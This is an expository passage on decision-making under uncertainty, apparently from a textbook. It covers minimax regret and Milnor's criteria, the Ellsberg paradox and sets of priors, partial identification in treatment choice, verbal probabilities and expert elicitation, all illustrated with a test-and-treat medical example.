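An action with utility 0 in the first two states and 1 in the third, written (0, 0, 1), is as good as (1, 1, 0). Each has equal utilities in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in how the states are labelled, so they are equally good. Relabelling the states also shows that (1, 1, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 1), so (0, 0, 1) is as good as (0, 1, 1). Any action (0, m, 1), with m between 0 and 1, ranks between these two, so it is equally good, and only an action's best and worst utilities matter.

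Yet (0, 1, 1) dominates (0, 0, 1). If we strengthen the second condition so that a dominating action must rank strictly higher, the four conditions cannot all hold. In practice one can use dominance to break ties, as Savage proposed for minimax rules, but the result is still uncomfortable. Without probabilities or a privileged way to divide the world into states, the decision maker has no basis for saying how much the middle cases should count. Minimax regret avoids the theorem's conclusion only because its ranking of two actions can depend on which other actions are available.

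### Milnor's comparison

The mathematician John Milnor put the main criteria side by side. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a research memorandum that he published as a book chapter in 1954, set out properties that a criterion might have and worked out which criteria have them. He included the old rule, often named after Laplace, of giving every state the same probability. All four criteria have some basic properties, such as preferring an action that is better in every state. Four other properties separate them:

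| Property | Equal probabilities | Minimax loss | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option never changes the ranking of old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same loss to every action in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Counting one state as two changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good actions is never worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

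Most of these failures appear in the running example. Subtracting 2 from both losses for an ill patient turned losses into regrets and changed the minimax loss choice from "always treat" to "treat if positive". If the states are given equal probabilities, the patient has a 1/2 chance of being ill, and the two rules tie. If the doctor counts a mild and a severe form of the illness as separate states with the same losses, the chance of illness rises to 2/3 and "always treat" is better. If the doctor instead divides the healthy patients into two groups, the chance falls to 1/3 and "treat if positive" is better.

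Hurwicz's criterion fails the last test when the decision maker is fairly optimistic. Suppose α is 0.7, and winning a bet has utility 1 and losing it has utility 0. A bet on an event and a bet against it both score 0.7. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an expected utility of 0.5 whether or not the event occurs, so it scores only 0.5.

No criterion can have all of Milnor's properties. The first two, together with the basic ones, force the decision maker to give all states equal probability, which violates the third. People have looked for ways around such results. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight desirable properties that none of the common criteria satisfies, and finds that applying minimax regret repeatedly satisfies them, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions.

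Choosing a criterion therefore means choosing which property to give up. For a doctor with a cheap and informative test, the property in the second row seems the most important, because a criterion without it can lead the doctor to reject the test over a harm that no one can prevent. The property in the first row matters more to a committee whose members can add options to the agenda.

### Who uses which criterion

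Minimax loss makes most sense against a real opponent, such as a thief who studies the locks before choosing a door. It also suits a decision maker who would be ruined by a loss above some level, because regret does not measure the absolute size of a loss. A regret of 1 counts the same whether the patient would otherwise be well or close to death.

Minimax regret suits people who have to answer for their decisions. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it for elected officials for this reason. The recommendation may reflect officials' incentives better than the public's interests, since a voter might prefer an official who does well on average to one who is never badly embarrassed.

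Savage's own defence of the rule concerned group decisions. Peter is certain that 55% of voters supported a proposal, and Paul is certain that 55% opposed it. They must place a single joint bet on which side won, and may first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. If they agree in advance to bet on whichever side leads in the sample, each believes there is about a 0.0008 chance that the sample will mislead them. Without the sample, the best compromise is a coin toss, which each believes has a 1/2 chance of picking the wrong side. Both can accept the plan, even though the sample won't change either man's mind about the voters and the one whose side trails will attribute the result to bad luck.

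Savage saw scientific communities as groups of this kind, and thought the rule could work when observations are cheap enough to make everyone's worst regret small. But he listed several faults. An opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or a hundred do, and members can gain by exaggerating their views. He also doubted that people would keep to a hypothetical agreement if its result disappointed them.

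Savage later lost confidence in the minimax theory of statistics. Giocoli quotes him as calling it "an acknowledged failure" in 1961. In his 1971 preface to the second edition of his book, Savage listed minimax rules among ill-founded methods that could succeed only accidentally and approximately. By then he believed that a careful study of admissibility leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

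Economists who study policy choice have taken up minimax regret, largely through Manski's work. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, describes expected regret as the mainstream measure in this field, where researchers use it to design trials and to judge rules for turning trial results into recommendations. He suggests imagining that a government had to compensate everyone it assigned to the wrong policy. The worst expected regret would then be the largest bill the government should expect from a given research design. This guarantee is an average over all the samples the design could produce, so it does not apply to the recommendation from any one sample.

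Opocher also reports a common complaint that the state producing the worst regret is often so extreme that hardly anyone would think it plausible. He suggests recalculating the worst case after the data arrive, using only the states that remain possible. States ruled out by the data would then no longer determine the policy. However, this would give up part of the original guarantee, which the researcher had to calculate before seeing any data.

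## When the evidence supports only a range

A doctor may have some evidence about how common an illness is, but not enough to justify a single figure. Suppose three small studies of similar patients found that 1%, 10% and 30% of them were ill, and the doctor has no good reason to trust one study over the others. The doctor would be assuming more than the studies support by choosing a prior of 10%, and would be ignoring the studies by using a worst-case criterion that allows for any probability of illness.

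### Risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. An insurer can work out the chance of a fire from records of many similar houses, but the founder of a new kind of business has no similar cases to count. Knight's "risk" is unrelated to the risk of a decision rule, and his "uncertainty" is close to what later writers call ambiguity.

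Knight thought the distinction mattered mainly for groups of cases. An insurer who knows the odds and covers thousands of houses can predict the combined losses with near certainty. In a single case he saw "no difference for conduct", because a person with only an opinion still turns it into something like odds and acts on them. He thought that someone betting on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls would have to treat the two colours as equally likely.

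### The Ellsberg urn

Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not act on such odds. His urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball at random, and each bet pays $100 or nothing:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
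| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they pick the bet with the known chance. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. With only two prizes, the bet with the higher expected utility is simply the one more likely to win. Preferring red to black therefore means that

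P(red) > P(black),

and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

The worst-case criteria don't explain the pattern either. Every bet has a worst result of $0 and a best result of $100, so minimax loss and Hurwicz's criterion rank all four equally.

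Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting the choices to colleagues and giving them time to reconsider. Some kept to the axioms, while others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Savage had corrected his own answers to the Allais choices, but he stood by his answers to Ellsberg's, even though they violated the axioms. Laboratory experiments in the 1960s and 1970s found the same pattern often enough to rule out carelessness as the main explanation. A minority of people prefer the bets with unknown chances, which also violates the axioms.

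The statistician Howard Raiffa objected by comparing two packages of bets, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, heads gives you the bet on red and tails gives you the bet on "black or yellow". In the second, heads gives you black and tails gives you "red or yellow". Whatever the colour of the ball, exactly one side of the coin wins in each package, so both give you a 1/2 chance and are equivalent. Yet someone with the common preferences likes the first package's bet better whether the coin lands heads or tails. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. This seems fair, since with the toss your chance of winning no longer depends on the unknown mix, which was the reason for the preference. But anyone who rejects Raiffa's conclusion has to explain why a preference that holds after heads and after tails should disappear before the toss.

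Ellsberg held that ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on whether the sources agree. A doctor with many contradictory studies can therefore face more ambiguity than one with a single good study.

### Sets of priors

Ellsberg noted that people are not completely ignorant about the urn. They know that the probability of red is 1/3 and that the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3, which describes a set of priors.

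In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a rule for choosing with such a set. The decision maker works out the expected utility of each action under every prior in the set, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the urn, the lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The rule therefore produces both of the common choices.

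Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for a single prior. They kept the requirements that preferences be complete, transitive and continuous, and that one action be ranked at least as high as another if its result is at least as good in every state. Their main change was to weaken the independence axiom, so that mixing two actions with a third must preserve their ranking only when the third has the same result in every state.

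The bets on black and yellow show why. Each bet's chance of winning could be as low as 0, but one does well when the other does badly. Choosing between them by coin toss wins half the time if the ball is black or yellow, so the overall chance of winning is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, whatever the proportions of black and yellow. An axiom called uncertainty aversion requires a mixture of two equally good actions to be at least as good as either.

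A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility and some set of priors make the rule reproduce them, but that set need not describe the person's evidence. A cautious person with good records could choose exactly like a bolder one with poor records. The economist Klaus Nehring (2016) warns that when an approach starts from tastes, aversion to ambiguity tends to obscure the ambiguity itself. The doctor with three studies avoids this problem by taking the range from the evidence and choosing separately how cautious to be.

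Statisticians had already suggested a similar criterion for partial prior information in the early 1950s, now called gamma-minimax after the Greek letter Γ for the set of priors. For each decision rule, we find the highest expected loss under any prior in Γ, then pick the rule for which this loss is lowest. The result is the Bayes decision if Γ contains only one prior and the minimax decision if it contains every possible prior.

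In the test-and-treat example, a prior between 1% and 30% gives:

| Rule | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 30% | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Always treat | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Treat if positive | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The doctor should follow the test. Never treating would be slightly better at 1%, but following the test is at most 0.13 worse than the best rule anywhere in the range, while never treating can be 2.02 worse.

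If the doctor can narrow the range to between 5% and 30%, she doesn't need a criterion for ambiguity, because the whole range lies between the cut-offs of 1/37 and 1/2. This is worth checking before arguing about how cautious to be.

Gamma-minimax has a weakness in this example. Every rule does worst at the highest prior, so the doctor acts as if the prior were known to be 30%, and the study that found 1% has no influence. If a fourth study found 60%, that one outlier would make the doctor treat everyone regardless of their test result.

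Ellsberg proposed a milder rule. It scores each action by a weighted average of its expected utility under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected utility in the set. The more the person trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose the doctor's best estimate is 10%, the range runs up to 60%, and the two get equal weight. The doctor then acts as if the prior were 35%, and follows the test. This looks more sensible, but the doctor now has to supply both the best estimate and the weight, because the studies determine neither.

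### Changing plans and refusing information

The most serious objection to sets of priors is that new information can make you want to reverse a choice you have already made. Suppose you chose the bet on "black or yellow" over the bet on "red or yellow", and before the ball is revealed someone offers to tell you whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, only red and black matter. Updating every prior in the set with Bayes' theorem then puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. By the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule you should now prefer red, and would want to swap your bet for the one you turned down.

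If you expect to make this swap, hearing the news makes you worse off, because your lowest chance of winning is 1/3 if you listen and 2/3 if you don't. Someone whose utility rises in proportion to money would pay up to $33 not to be told. A person with a single prior who updates it by Bayes' theorem never has a reason to refuse free information that affects nothing else.

Changing the method of updating doesn't solve this. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, studied a method that keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. "Not yellow" was most likely if all 60 non-red balls are black, so the probability of black becomes 2/3, and you would keep your bet on "black or yellow". But someone who had chosen red over black would now want to switch to black. Once yellow is ruled out, both original choices are between red and black, and the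 common preferences favour red in one and black in the other. Any method that considers only what can still happen must therefore conflict with one of those choices.

Another repair enlarges the set of priors so that it pairs every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the remaining balls. The decision maker then still prefers the original plan after hearing the news. But the larger set includes priors that put the probability of red at 1/9 or at 1, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are red.

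The best reply is probably to choose a whole plan in advance and keep to it, as one already does in Wald's theory. Free information can't hurt someone who does this, because one available plan is to ignore it. But you must sometimes carry out a plan that you would no longer choose. This may be harder for a doctor working alone than for a hospital, which can bind its staff to a written protocol.

The test-and-treat example doesn't have this problem. The highest prior gives the largest expected loss for both actions, before and after the test, so a doctor who plans to follow the test will still want to do so when the result arrives. With a prior between 1% and 30%, the worst expected loss after a positive result is 1.66 with treatment and 6.59 without it. After a negative result, it is 1.05 with treatment and 0.51 without it.

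### When more data would not help

Someone who could keep drawing balls from Ellsberg's urn and putting them back would eventually learn the mix of colors. Many medical questions are harder, because more data of the same kind would still leave a range of possible answers. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

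Suppose the records of a very large group of patients show that 60% received treatment A, which succeeded in 50% of them, and 40% received treatment B, which succeeded in 80%. Nobody knows how the doctors chose each patient's treatment. If they had chosen at random, B would be 30 percentage points better. But they may have given B to the patients who were likely to recover anyway.

To find A's success rate if everyone received it, we need to know how the patients who received B would have done on A. The records cannot show this, and a million more records of the same kind would not show it either. All we know is that their success rate would have been between 0 and 1. The overall rate for A is therefore

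0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (something between 0 and 1),

which lies between 0.30 and 0.70. For B the rate is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (something between 0 and 1),

which lies between 0.32 and 0.92. The width of each range is the share of patients who did not receive that treatment.

The two unknown numbers concern different patients, so any combination is possible. B's success rate could be as much as 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62 higher than A's, or as much as 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38 lower. With two treatments and a success rate as the outcome, the range for this difference is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero, so we can never tell from records of this kind which treatment is better unless we add an assumption.

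Assuming that the doctors chose at random would reduce the range to a single number, but few people would believe that assumption. Manski recommends starting with no assumptions and then adding the most believable ones. In his example, three clinicians' records, taken separately, put a survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients would respond equally well on average, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Both of these limits come from the two widest ranges. But if the clinicians see different kinds of patients, the narrow range may not contain the true rate.

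### Splitting patients between treatments

A health service that must give everyone the same treatment can compare the largest regret from each option. Choosing A could make the success rate up to 62 percentage points lower than choosing B would, and choosing B could make it up to 38 points lower than choosing A would, so B is the minimax-regret choice. B is also the maximin choice, but only because its lowest possible success rate is 0.32, slightly above A's 0.30. If B had succeeded in 70% of the patients who received it, its lowest possible rate would be 0.28 and A would be the maximin choice. B would still be the minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 42 points against 58 for A.

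The service may also be able to treat some patients with A and others with B. Let δ be the share who receive B. If B is better, the service loses the difference for the share 1 − δ who receive A, so the largest regret is 0.62(1 − δ). If A is better, the largest regret is 0.38δ. As with the randomised rule for the test, the worst case is smallest when the two are equal:

0.62(1 − δ) = 0.38δ, which gives δ = 0.62.

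The service should give B to 62% of patients, and its largest regret is then 0.62 × 0.38, or about 24 points. In general, if L and U are the lower and upper ends of each treatment's range and neither treatment is certain to be at least as good as the other, the share for B is

δ = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

Manski compares splitting to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Giving everyone the same treatment, whether A or B, risks a large mistake, while a split is certain to make a smaller one. A single coin toss that gave everyone B with probability 0.62 would have the same largest expected regret as the split, but everyone could still end up with a treatment that is 38 or 62 points worse. If the service splits the treatments and chooses at random who receives B, it can later compare the two groups to learn which treatment works better.

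The main objection to splitting is that it is unfair, because the service would knowingly treat similar patients differently and some would receive the worse treatment. Choosing at random gives everyone the same chance of B, but not the same result. The case for splitting also depends on using minimax regret. Someone who thinks that each unknown rate is 0.5 on average would expect success rates of 0.50 for A and 0.62 for B, and would give everyone B.

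### Sampled data with a range that remains

Real studies have both sampling error and uncertainty that a larger sample would not reduce. Suppose a trial abroad estimates how many percentage points a new treatment adds to the success rate. The estimate's sampling error is normal with standard deviation σ, and the effect on patients at home may differ from the effect abroad by up to k points in either direction. A larger trial would reduce σ but not k.

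Jörg Stoye solved this problem for minimax regret in 2012. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) combines his solution with later work. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the health service should treat everyone if the estimate is positive and no one if it is negative, just as it would if patients at home were certain to respond like those abroad. If k is larger, no rule that always follows the sign of the estimate is optimal, and the service has to randomise or split for some estimates.

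We can see where the threshold comes from by looking for the worst state for a service that follows the sign. Let μ be the effect abroad, and suppose the effect at home is as favourable as possible, μ + k. The expected regret is then

(μ + k) × P(estimate is negative).

A higher μ makes the mistake worse but less likely. When k is below the threshold, the worst μ is positive, so the estimate tends to have the right sign. When k is above the threshold, the worst μ is negative, so the estimate tends to have the wrong sign, and the service does better by not always following the trial.

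Above the threshold, one optimal rule treats no one if the estimate is below −k\* and everyone if it is above k\*. Between them, the share treated rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. The cut-off k\* is the positive solution of

k\*/(2k) − 1/2 + Φ(−k\*/σ) = 0,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose σ is 4 points, which puts the threshold at about 5. If k is 4, the service should treat everyone when the estimate is positive and no one when it is negative. If k is 6, the cut-off k\* is about 4.3. With an estimate of 3 points, the service should then treat (3 + 4.3)/8.6, or about 85%, of patients. With an estimate of 5, it should treat everyone, even though the effect at home could be anywhere from −1 to 11 points before allowing for sampling error.

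How much the service gains by randomising instead of following the sign depends on k and σ. When k is 6, randomising lowers its largest expected regret by a negligible amount, from 3.02 points to 3.00. When k is 10, the reduction is from 5.5 points to 5.0. In a very large trial, where σ is close to zero, the largest expected regret from following the sign is nearly twice that of the randomised rule.

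Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian education subsidy for students with high test scores and little family wealth. Data on students near the cut-offs suggest that raising the required score would result in a loss of about $6,300 per excluded student, after counting the money saved. The effect on students further from the cut-off is uncertain, so they tried three assumptions about how quickly it could change and three sizes of increase. In five of the nine cases, the range around the estimate excludes zero and the rule is not to raise the score. In the other four, the rule is to raise it with a probability between 6% and 24%. Qiu and Stoye admit that their assumptions about the speed of change, which determine whether the government should randomise, are ad hoc.

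The theory also assumes exactly normal errors with a known σ, which real samples provide only approximately. The approximation improves as the sample grows, which is the usual justification for it, but here σ would also shrink towards zero while k stayed the same, so eventually only k would matter. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, avoid this by letting k shrink at the same rate as σ. They also focus on the hardest case, which in this example is an effect of zero abroad, and obtain the same threshold for large samples. If a data set is so large that only k matters, they recommend treating the estimates as exact and using the simpler formulas for known ranges.

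Kohei Yata has extended the exact results to problems with several estimates, such as trials from different countries, provided the possible states have a certain symmetry. The last step usually requires a computer. Other economists replace the unknown part of the loss with its worst value before they average over the data. This can lead to different rules, so researchers have not agreed on one definition of the best rule for large samples.

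Qiu and Stoye acknowledge that randomising may be controversial. An official would have to tell the public that a lottery decided a national policy, or which of two similar patients received a drug. The criterion also doesn't determine the odds, because infinitely many rules share the lowest maximum regret. With σ at 4, k at 6 and an estimate of 3, another optimal rule treats 87% of patients instead of 85%. One advantage of the straight-line rule is that it randomises over the smallest range of estimates within a broad class of optimal rules. When k is only slightly above the threshold, an official who dislikes lotteries could still follow the sign of the estimate and raise the maximum regret only slightly.

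## Uncertainty expressed in words or rankings

Qualitative uncertainty is doubt that people state in words, grades or rankings instead of numbers. Doctors, for example, often have only a colleague's remark that an illness is "unlikely", a guideline's "low quality" rating for the evidence, or a reviewer's warning that a model may be missing something.

Uncertainty expressed in words or rankings can involve three different problems. "Illness is unlikely" is a vague statement about a probability, and it defines a set of priors once someone specifies which probabilities "unlikely" covers. "Moderate improvement is better than slight improvement" ranks two outcomes but gives no utilities, so how much better one is remains unknown. "The model may be missing something" expresses doubt about whether the decision table contains the right actions, states and consequences. Better clinic records could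 replace "unlikely" with a figure, but they would not show how much a patient values a moderate improvement, and neither kind of information helps if the best treatment is not in the table.

### What a ranking can settle

In the test-and-treat example, "illness is less likely than not" puts the prior below 1/2, where following the test is better than treating everyone. This comparison alone rules out one of the three admissible rules, but it doesn't settle whether to follow the test or never treat, because that choice changes at a prior of 1/37. Even "very unlikely", if it means "below 10%", leaves that choice open, since it allows priors on both sides of 1/37. "Less likely than not, but more common than one in thirty" would be enough to choose following the test.

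A ranking of outcomes can also eliminate some decision rules. Suppose the doctor knows only that the outcomes, from best to worst, are healthy and untreated, healthy and treated, ill and treated, and ill and untreated. This rules out "treat if negative", because "treat if positive" gives a higher chance of the better outcome both when the patient is ill (0.9 rather than 0.1) and when the patient is healthy (0.8 rather than 0.2). But the ranking isn't enough to choose among the other three rules, because each is best for some losses in that order.

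Sometimes two rankings are enough together. Suppose there is no test, treating an ill patient brings a gain of B, and treating a healthy one does harm of H. If the probability of illness is p, treatment lowers the expected loss by

pB − (1 − p)H.

If illness is at least as likely as not and B is larger than H, this is positive whatever the exact numbers are, so the doctor should treat. If illness is less likely than not, B is less probable than H, so the doctor needs to know how much larger B is.

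### How people read verbal probabilities

A word such as "unlikely" can settle a choice only if the speaker and the listener agree on which probabilities it covers. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand such words. On average, people took "rare" to mean about 10%, "unlikely" 18%, "possible" 43% and "likely" 72%. Individual answers varied widely, from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so one person's "rare" can be more probable than another's "common". Adding "very" to "common" raised the average only from 59% to 60%.

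Official definitions have not stopped people from misreading words for probability. European guidance on drug labels uses "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, and "common" for those between 1% and 10%. Lay people take "rare" to mean a probability about a hundred times higher than the official one. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% misread the official terms.

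Experts' scales also disagree with one another. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, give two official meanings of "very unlikely": below 10% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 5% to 20% for US intelligence agencies. If the doctor in the example heard these words used about the illness, the best rule would depend on whose meaning applied:

| Phrase | Meaning | Probability | Best rule |
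|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Climate panel | Below 10% | Never treat or treat if positive |
| Very unlikely | US intelligence | 5–20% | Treat if positive |
| Rare | European drug labels | 0.01–0.1% | Never treat |
| Rare | Average lay reading | About 10% | Treat if positive |
| Common | European drug labels | 1–10% | Never treat or treat if positive |
| Common | Average lay reading | About 59% | Always treat |

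Wintle and colleagues tested ways to clarify probability phrases on 924 people, who read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers had in mind. The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the official range for the phrase. Someone who answered 1–15% when the official range was 5–20% would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they span together. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets after each phrase. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, largely because fewer than half the participants clicked on it.

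Describing a probability in words can also imply a recommendation that a number would not. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

However, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, report that several reviews found individuals fairly consistent in their own use of such words, though other studies dispute this. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, another systematic review, identified five terms that lay people and health professionals interpreted reliably. A short agreed vocabulary might therefore work within one clinic. But Andreadis and colleagues found that in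 10 of 12 groups, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words, so there is little reason to omit available numbers.

Grades of evidence raise a further difficulty because they describe how far to trust an estimate, not how large it is. The widely used GRADE system sorts medical evidence into high, moderate, low and very low certainty. If a 10% estimate is graded "low certainty", a reader cannot tell whether the true figure might be 5% or 40%. *A Multi-Country Survey Examining Payer and HTA Expert Perceptions of Decision Uncertainty* (Loos, Wright and colleagues, June 2026) asked 25 people who pay for or assess health technologies to attach probabilities to common terms. Their answers varied even for GRADE's defined grades. The sample is small, but the grades are meant to help people in these roles.

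### Outcomes that people can only rank

Suppose a patient with a spinal injury can choose between a treatment that is certain to bring a slight improvement and an experimental one that has a 50% chance of bringing a moderate improvement and otherwise has no effect. Everyone ranks a moderate improvement above a slight one, and a slight one above none, but this ranking is not enough to determine which treatment to choose.

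Korem, Duek and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling decision-making under uncertainty with qualitative outcomes*, asked 66 people in person and 332 online to make many such choices. The experimental treatment offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of a moderate improvement, a major improvement or complete recovery. In half the trials, a grey bar made the chance ambiguous by hiding part of the picture that showed it. The participants also made similar choices about money.

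The researchers then inferred a value for each outcome from each person's choices, assuming only that higher-ranked outcomes had higher values. For the in-person group, the average values were 6.9 for a slight improvement, 15.9 for a moderate one, 23.0 for a major one and 27.2 for complete recovery. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete recovery), these are about 0.26, 0.59, 0.85 and 1. Someone with these values would choose the experimental treatment whenever its chance of a moderate improvement was above 6.9/15.9, or about 43%.

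This is the lottery method of measuring utilities again, with the chances fixed in advance and the values inferred from many choices. The values differ from ranks. Numbering the outcomes 1 to 4 would put the switching point at 1/2 instead of 43%, and adding another grade between "slight" and "moderate" would move it to 1/3, even though the patient's prospects would be the same.

Xu, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes*, nevertheless found ranks useful for predicting behaviour. They gave a similar task to 429 people online, 272 of whom repeated it nine months later. They compared two models on the choices about money, and the one that used ranks predicted those choices better than the one that used people's ratings of how pleasant each outcome would be. Willingness to take risks with health correlated only moderately with willingness to take risks with money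 (about 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match). Even the same medical choices, made nine months apart, had a correlation of only 0.46. A utility inferred from one session may therefore be an unreliable basis for a patient's treatment.

Both experiments used an imaginary injury. Xu and colleagues excluded 50 people in the first round because they often preferred a chance of an outcome to the same outcome for certain. Korem and colleagues' model also has so many adjustable values that it may partly fit noise. When they simulated noisy choices from a standard utility curve, their model beat the curve that had generated the data. This result points to overfitting by the test they had set themselves, though they took it as a sign that the model adapts well to noisy data.

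### Doubts about the model

Structural uncertainty is doubt about how an analyst has built a model, rather than about the numbers in it. In *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, Bojke, Claxton and colleagues sort it into four kinds: doubt about which treatments to compare, which events to include, which statistical method to use, and what is clinically true. They argue that analysts should quantify these doubts inside the model, because otherwise the model can't show whether research to resolve them is worthwhile.

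In the test-and-treat example, suppose a colleague suspects that the drug does nothing for this form of the illness except cause side effects. Treating an ill patient would then have a loss of 10 + 1 = 11 instead of 2. Let q be the probability that the colleague is right. With a prior of 10%, following the test has an expected loss of 0.46 + 0.81q, and never treating still has an expected loss of 1. The test remains the better choice as long as q is below 2/3, so the doctor can make this choice knowing only that the drug probably works.

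Analysts of real models have dozens of such doubts, and tend to report only the ones that are easy to quantify. Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of the TRansparent Uncertainty ASsessmenT (TRUST) Tool*, designed a checklist for the models that health services use to decide which treatments to fund. It is a grid. The rows are the parts of a model: its scope, its structure, the selection of evidence, the inputs (such as effectiveness, side effects, quality of life and costs), the computer implementation and the results. The columns are five sources of uncertainty:

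- Transparency: the description or justification is unclear.
- Methods: the analyst departed from good practice or official guidelines.
- Imprecision: the samples are small, the intervals wide or the data immature.
- Bias and indirectness: the evidence may be skewed, or may come from different patients or settings.
- Unavailability: there are no data.

The analyst answers yes or no in each cell. For each part of the model, they then record whether the probabilistic sensitivity analysis or a separate scenario covers the problem. The probabilistic sensitivity analysis reruns the model with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Finally, the analyst judges whether the problem's effect on cost-effectiveness is likely to be high, low, absent or unknown.

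Grimm and colleagues tried the grid on six assessments, five Dutch and one British, covering five drugs and a method of breast cancer screening. All six relied on clinical evidence from a different setting than the one being decided on, and five projected results beyond the period of the data. Some of the most important doubts concerned bias and indirectness, which analysts often leave out of the probabilistic analysis.

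In the British case, pembrolizumab for Hodgkin lymphoma, the company estimated survival after a stem cell transplant from a study of 13 patients, and its probabilistic analysis allowed for this small sample. But the model also assumed that every transplant happened at one fixed time, and neither the probabilistic analysis nor any of the company's original scenarios allowed for error in that assumption. The reviewers thought both problems were likely to have a high impact, but a reader who looked only at the calculated spread of results would have missed the uncertainty about transplant timing.

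An early version of TRUST included severity scores. Grimm and colleagues dropped them because assessors disagreed about the scores, spent a long time on them, and might have mistaken them for measurements. The final version takes about an hour for someone who already knows the model. It makes doubts harder to overlook, but a red cell does not show which way an error would push the result, and the number of red cells does not measure the total uncertainty. The case studies showed that people could use the tool, but they did not show that it improved committees' decisions.

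Most other methods require someone to supply numbers at this point. *Comprehensive Review of Methods to Assess Uncertainty in Health Economic Evaluations* (2023) found 80 methods: 30 for identifying uncertainty, 28 for analysing it and 22 for communicating it. Almost all the methods for analysis and communication required analysts to quantify the uncertainty. The review concluded that the field may need either to use expert judgement more to produce numbers or to develop new methods for uncertainty expressed only in words.

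### Turning expert judgement into numbers

Structured expert elicitation is a planned procedure for turning what experts believe about an unknown quantity into a probability distribution. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare five versions used in health care. The main steps are similar:

1. The organisers choose a quantity that experts could in principle observe, such as how many of 1,000 patients with certain symptoms have the illness.
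2. They recruit experts and train them to express beliefs as probabilities. The training covers common errors, such as staying too close to the first number that comes to mind or judging an event likely because examples are easy to recall.
3. Each expert describes a whole distribution, not just a best guess. The organisers may fix several intervals and ask for the probability of each, or fix the probabilities and ask for the values, such as the number that the truth is equally likely to be above or below.
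4. The experts give their reasons, see what their answers imply, and may revise them.
5. The organisers combine the answers, either by averaging them or by leading the group to a consensus.
6. They fit a distribution that the model can use, and report how they got it.

Suppose two experts give these probabilities for the share of similar patients who are ill:

| | Below 3% | 3–10% | 10–50% | Above 50% |
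|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expert B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |

For a single patient, the prior is the mean of the distribution. If we use the middle of each interval, the prior is about 6% for expert A, 15% for expert B and 11% for the average. All three priors lead the doctor to follow the test.

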